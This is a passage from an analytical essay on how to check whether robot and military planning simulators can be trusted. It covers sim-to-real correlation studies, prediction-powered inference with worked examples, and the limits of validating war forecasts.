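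Many researchers check a simulator by testing several robot policies both in simulation and on real robots, then comparing the success rates. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 if the plotted pairs of success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the rankings and is 1 if the two orders are identical. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares a neural network simulator with a public leaderboard of real tests and reports r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970 for eight policies. The correlation improved as the number of trials increased.

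A simulator's success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, with r = 0.98 and 0.99, but in five of the six comparisons its success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points too low. If a simulator underestimated every policy by exactly ten points, r would be 1. Rankings of three policies are also easy to get right by luck, since a random order is correct one time in six.

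*H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task instead of ranking only four methods at a time. The pooled correlation is more stable, but it can be high merely because the same tasks are easy in the simulator and on the real robots, which wouldn't help someone choose between methods.

The real success rates in such comparisons are uncertain too, because they come from few trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 starting set-ups per task, the same number as in the river-crossing trial. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 trials for each saved version of a policy. In the 2025 paper, simulated success rates generally rose and fell with the real ones during training, even where the two differed.

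Badithela and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of real results. Each real trial has a simulated twin with the same starting conditions. In its simpler form, the estimate of the real success rate is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ

In the first term, Yᵢ is the result of real trial i, fᵢ is the result of its simulated twin, and n is the number of pairs. This term, called the rectifier, estimates the simulator's average error. The second term is the average result of N additional simulated trials.

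For the river crossing, let 10,000 simulated runs succeed 80% of the time. Of the 20 real exercises, 12 succeed, while 16 of their simulated twins do. The rectifier is (12 − 16)/20 = −0.2, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The exercises alone also give 60%, so any benefit has to come from a smaller margin of error. That depends on how well the simulator predicts individual exercises:

| Method | Twins with the same result as the exercise | Standard error |
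|---|---|---|
| Exercises alone | Not used | 11 points |
| Combined, good simulator | 16 of 20 | 9 points |
| Combined, poor simulator | 12 of 20 | 13 points |

With the good simulator, all four mismatches are simulated successes that failed in reality, and the 20 pairs are then as informative as 30 exercises without a simulator. With the poor simulator, six mismatches are simulated successes that failed in reality and two are simulated failures that succeeded, and the staff would do better to ignore the simulator. In general, when real and simulated results vary equally and N is very large, this form of the method helps only if the correlation between twins is above 0.5. The 0.98 in *DREAM* is a different correlation, which compared the average success rates of policies, and a simulator can rank policies very well while predicting individual trials poorly.

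In tests with two robot policies, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach a given precision. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to precise robot handling tasks. A similar reduction would cut the 41 exercises in the earlier calculation to between 31 and 33, which would be worthwhile but still leave a large programme.

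The method's guarantee also holds only if the real trials are a random sample of the situations in question. To correct the forecast for a trained agent's unusual plan, the staff would have to run exercises of that plan or similar ones.

### Rerunning the plans in other simulators

When real trials are scarce, the staff can at least find out whether the recommendation depends on doubtful assumptions. It builds several versions of the simulator, each consistent with what it knows, and evaluates the same plans in all of them. A hypothetical result might look like this:

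| Simulator | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Losses follow the linear law | 58% | 71% | 55% |
| Roads a third slower | 76% | 72% | 60% |
| Shorter range for Red's radar | 83% | 75% | 70% |

Plan C is worse than Plan B in every version, so the staff can drop it without knowing which version is right. The choice between A and B depends on which law losses follow. Plan A is 13 points worse than B under the linear law, while B is never more than 8 points worse than A. A staff with no evidence about the law might therefore prefer B, or try to learn more about losses before choosing.

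The agents on both sides should train again in each version of the simulator. Otherwise Red will keep using tactics that suit the original, and the plans may look more robust than they are. Even then, agreement among the versions can't rule out a mistake they all share.

A robotics experiment shows how much rankings can change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies, called A to E here, that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The researchers ran 11,800 trials in three simulators and 1,115 on real robots, using nine tabletop tasks. They changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and ranked the policies from best to worst:

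| What changed | Real robots | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | E C A D B | C B A E D | E D C A B | C E B A D |
| Positions of objects | C A E B D | C E A D B | E C D A B | C E A B D |
| Wording of instructions | C A B E D | C A B E D | C E D A B | C E B A D |
| Unfamiliar objects | C E A D B | C A B E D | Not tested | C E B A D |

The average Spearman correlation with the real rankings was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena matched the real ranking exactly when the wording changed, but its correlation was zero when lighting and image quality changed. A simulator that has passed one test may therefore fail a closely related one.

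The simulators identified the best real policy in 8 of 11 comparisons, the same score as always answering "C". Some of the disagreement may be luck, because each policy had only five real attempts per task under each type of change.

A small amount of extra training for the policies in REALM raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, although the paper warns that too much of this training can hide how well a policy copes with new conditions. The simulators that ranked the policies most accurately also tended to reproduce the causes of the policies' failures. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance most on the real robots and in REALM, whereas changes in position did so in VLA-Arena. A military staff could similarly check whether simulated crossings fail for the same reasons as crossings in exercises.

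### Matching the evidence to the use

A system may be good enough for one job and not for another:

| Use | What the staff concludes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Red could attack the fuel convoy here | People confirm the flaw by other means |
| Ranking plans | Plan B is better than Plan A | The order holds across simulators, opponents and training runs, and in some real comparisons |
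| Stating a probability | The crossing succeeds 80% of the time | Enough real outcomes, under similar conditions, to test that figure |

Using a system to find flaws in a plan requires the least evidence that it is reliable, because a person can check each flaw it reports. If it reports an unguarded road behind Blue's position, an officer can look at the map, and a false alarm only wastes some time.

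A system can rank plans correctly even if it overrates them all by the same amount, but errors that differ between plans can change the order. If it gives plan A an 80% chance of success and plan B 74%, but overrates A by 7 points more than B, then B is actually the better plan. An error shared by all the plans still matters when someone relies on the probabilities themselves.

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, gives a theory of how to use a model that nobody has validated. He was writing at RAND, mostly about combat models. A model is "bad" in his sense if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if there is no clear evidence either way. He finds six legitimate uses:

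- organising data;
- running part of an automatic system whose results people can measure directly;
- supporting an argument from a worst or best case;
- prompting ideas;
- illustrating an idea that someone wants to sell;
- training people to behave in a certain way.

The best-case argument is especially useful for military plans. Hodges's example is JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons do better than in real combat because they work as advertised. If an exotic weapon does badly even in JANUS, an analyst has grounds to reject it, but a good result is no reason to buy it. Similarly, a Blue plan that loses in a simulator whose errors all favour Blue would presumably lose in reality. It is hard to show that the errors all favour Blue, and Hodges notes that this gets harder as a model becomes more complicated.

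Using a model to search for flaws is a way of prompting ideas, and Hodges insists that a bad model used this way "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". He proposes a cheeky baseline in which his 15-year-old nephew writes numbers in the blanks of a briefing chart, and analysts discard the charts they can't explain and investigate the rest. A combat model's numbers also need outside confirmation, so the fair comparison is how many good ideas each source produces for its cost. A staff could likewise compare a self-play system with a human red team by counting the confirmed flaws each finds for the same money.

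RAND's more recent advice is also to consider starting with narrow systems for smaller problems. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of reinforcement learning to help commanders run operations. It found possible solutions to individual problems, such as the amount of training data or the difficulty of defining goals precisely, but none that covered all the problems a broad military application would probably have. It also predicted that people would distrust systems whose decisions they can't reasonably evaluate. RAND based the report on scenarios and a workshop, so its findings are informed judgement rather than measurements of how such systems perform.

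The final decision should specify which uses are allowed. A staff might permit a system to search for Red attacks on brigade-level river crossings, but forbid quoting its win probabilities in a briefing. DoD's instruction requires a record of the exact version tested, its intended use and its limitations. For a learning system, the version has to include the trained policies as well as the simulator, because another training run may produce different advice from the same code.

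### Wars happen only once

Critics object that this kind of assessment can't work for war, because nobody can fight the same war 41 times and an enemy who loses once will change tactics. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College make the related argument that data on future war are incomplete and speculative, and that assumptions about enemy behaviour compound across thousands of simulated ships, aircraft and vehicles. They add that detailed charts then make the result look like a prediction. In their view, wargames are for studying how people make decisions, and anyone seeking precise forecasts from them misunderstands their purpose.

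They still suggest using models before a game to estimate the likely results of common engagements, such as a submarine meeting a minefield, and during it to work out which sensors can detect which forces. Those are narrower questions with better data.

One reply to the objection is that the parts of a war repeat, even if the whole doesn't. Under DoD's manual, testers who lack data may break a model up and validate each part and the connections between the parts. A staff can measure how fast engineers build a bridge or how often a radar detects a drone. But small uncertainties in the parts become large ones in the whole. Suppose a campaign has five independent stages that must all succeed, each with an estimated 90% chance. The campaign then has a 59% chance of success. If each estimate could be off by 5 points either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 77%. Testing each stage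 separately also misses anything that links the stages, such as an enemy who learns from the first stage.

A staff can also test a system on past wars, giving it only what planners knew beforehand. This avoids adjusting an army's quality until the model matches a known result. But few wars are suitable, and developers who know how they ended may unintentionally build that knowledge into the simulator. A year of exercises could provide many more tests, with hundreds of dated predictions about smaller matters such as arrival times, losses and Red's next move. A good record on these would justify more trust in similar predictions, but not in a prediction about whether a government will surrender.

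*Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) accepts that real-world tests of complex strategies are often impossible, and proposes basing trust on explanations that military or business experts can follow. The proposed system would show possible futures, answer "what if" questions, and flag situations unlike those in its training. These features would help officers find mistakes, but a convincing explanation can still rest on a false assumption about the enemy. An explanation also can't establish whether a plan works 80% of the time or 60%.

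Planners have to make forecasts with or without a validated model. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) observe that military planners often work with models whose validity or data are uncertain, sometimes massively so. Expert judgement about wars is equally hard to validate, and it did poorly in Green's tests on real conflicts. This is a good reason to compare a system with the people it would advise instead of demanding perfection, but it doesn't justify giving a precise probability. DoD accepts in its manual that some questions can't be answered. Where no live data exist, testers must discuss a model's results in the context of its limitations, and in some cases they may have to refuse accreditation.
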